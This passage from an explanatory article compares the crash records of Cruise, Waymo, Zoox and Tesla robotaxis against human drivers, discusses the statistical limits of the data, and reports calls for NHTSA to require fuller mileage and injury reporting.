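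Crashes that other drivers cause can serve as a rough substitute for mileage, because a car that drives further gets hit more often. Cruise's cars may have been the main contributor to 9 crashes and were not the main contributor to 32, a ratio of 0.28. Waymo's counts were 10 and 54, a ratio of 0.19. This is weak evidence that Cruise's cars drove worse, and the difference could easily be chance. A car that brakes abruptly also gets hit more often, which would lower its ratio and make its driving look better.

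Zoox, owned by Amazon, had ten police-reportable crashes in the study, none recorded as driverless. It began public rides in 2025, after the study period.

Tesla's cars had driven only about 380,000 miles without a supervisor by late July 2026, according to Electrek. Human drivers in Austin, where the service began, would average one or two police-reportable crashes over that distance, so even a record of no crashes would be weak evidence that Tesla's cars are safer. Showing with 95% confidence that their injury crash rate is below the human rate there would take about 2.1 million miles without an injury crash.

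Tesla publishes figures for cars with a person at the wheel. Drivers using its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software travel about 2.9 million miles between major collisions, compared with 505,000 for all drivers, according to *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*. The ratio of 5.7 is close to Waymo's 5.6 for injury crashes, but it measures the software together with an attentive driver, who can take over before a crash. Drivers may also switch the software on mainly where driving is easy.

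There is now enough evidence to say whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on city streets, at least for injuries. For the industry as a whole, Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) is still correct to answer "We Don't Know" in its headline.

Teoh and colleagues recommend that NHTSA require every company to report its mileage by month and place, separating driverless from supervised driving. NHTSA could also require companies to report injuries on the scale police use, so that researchers would not have to read hundreds of crash descriptions. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that Waymo supports better reporting and that the industry's association has proposed a national data repository, but that legislation was stalled in Congress in July.
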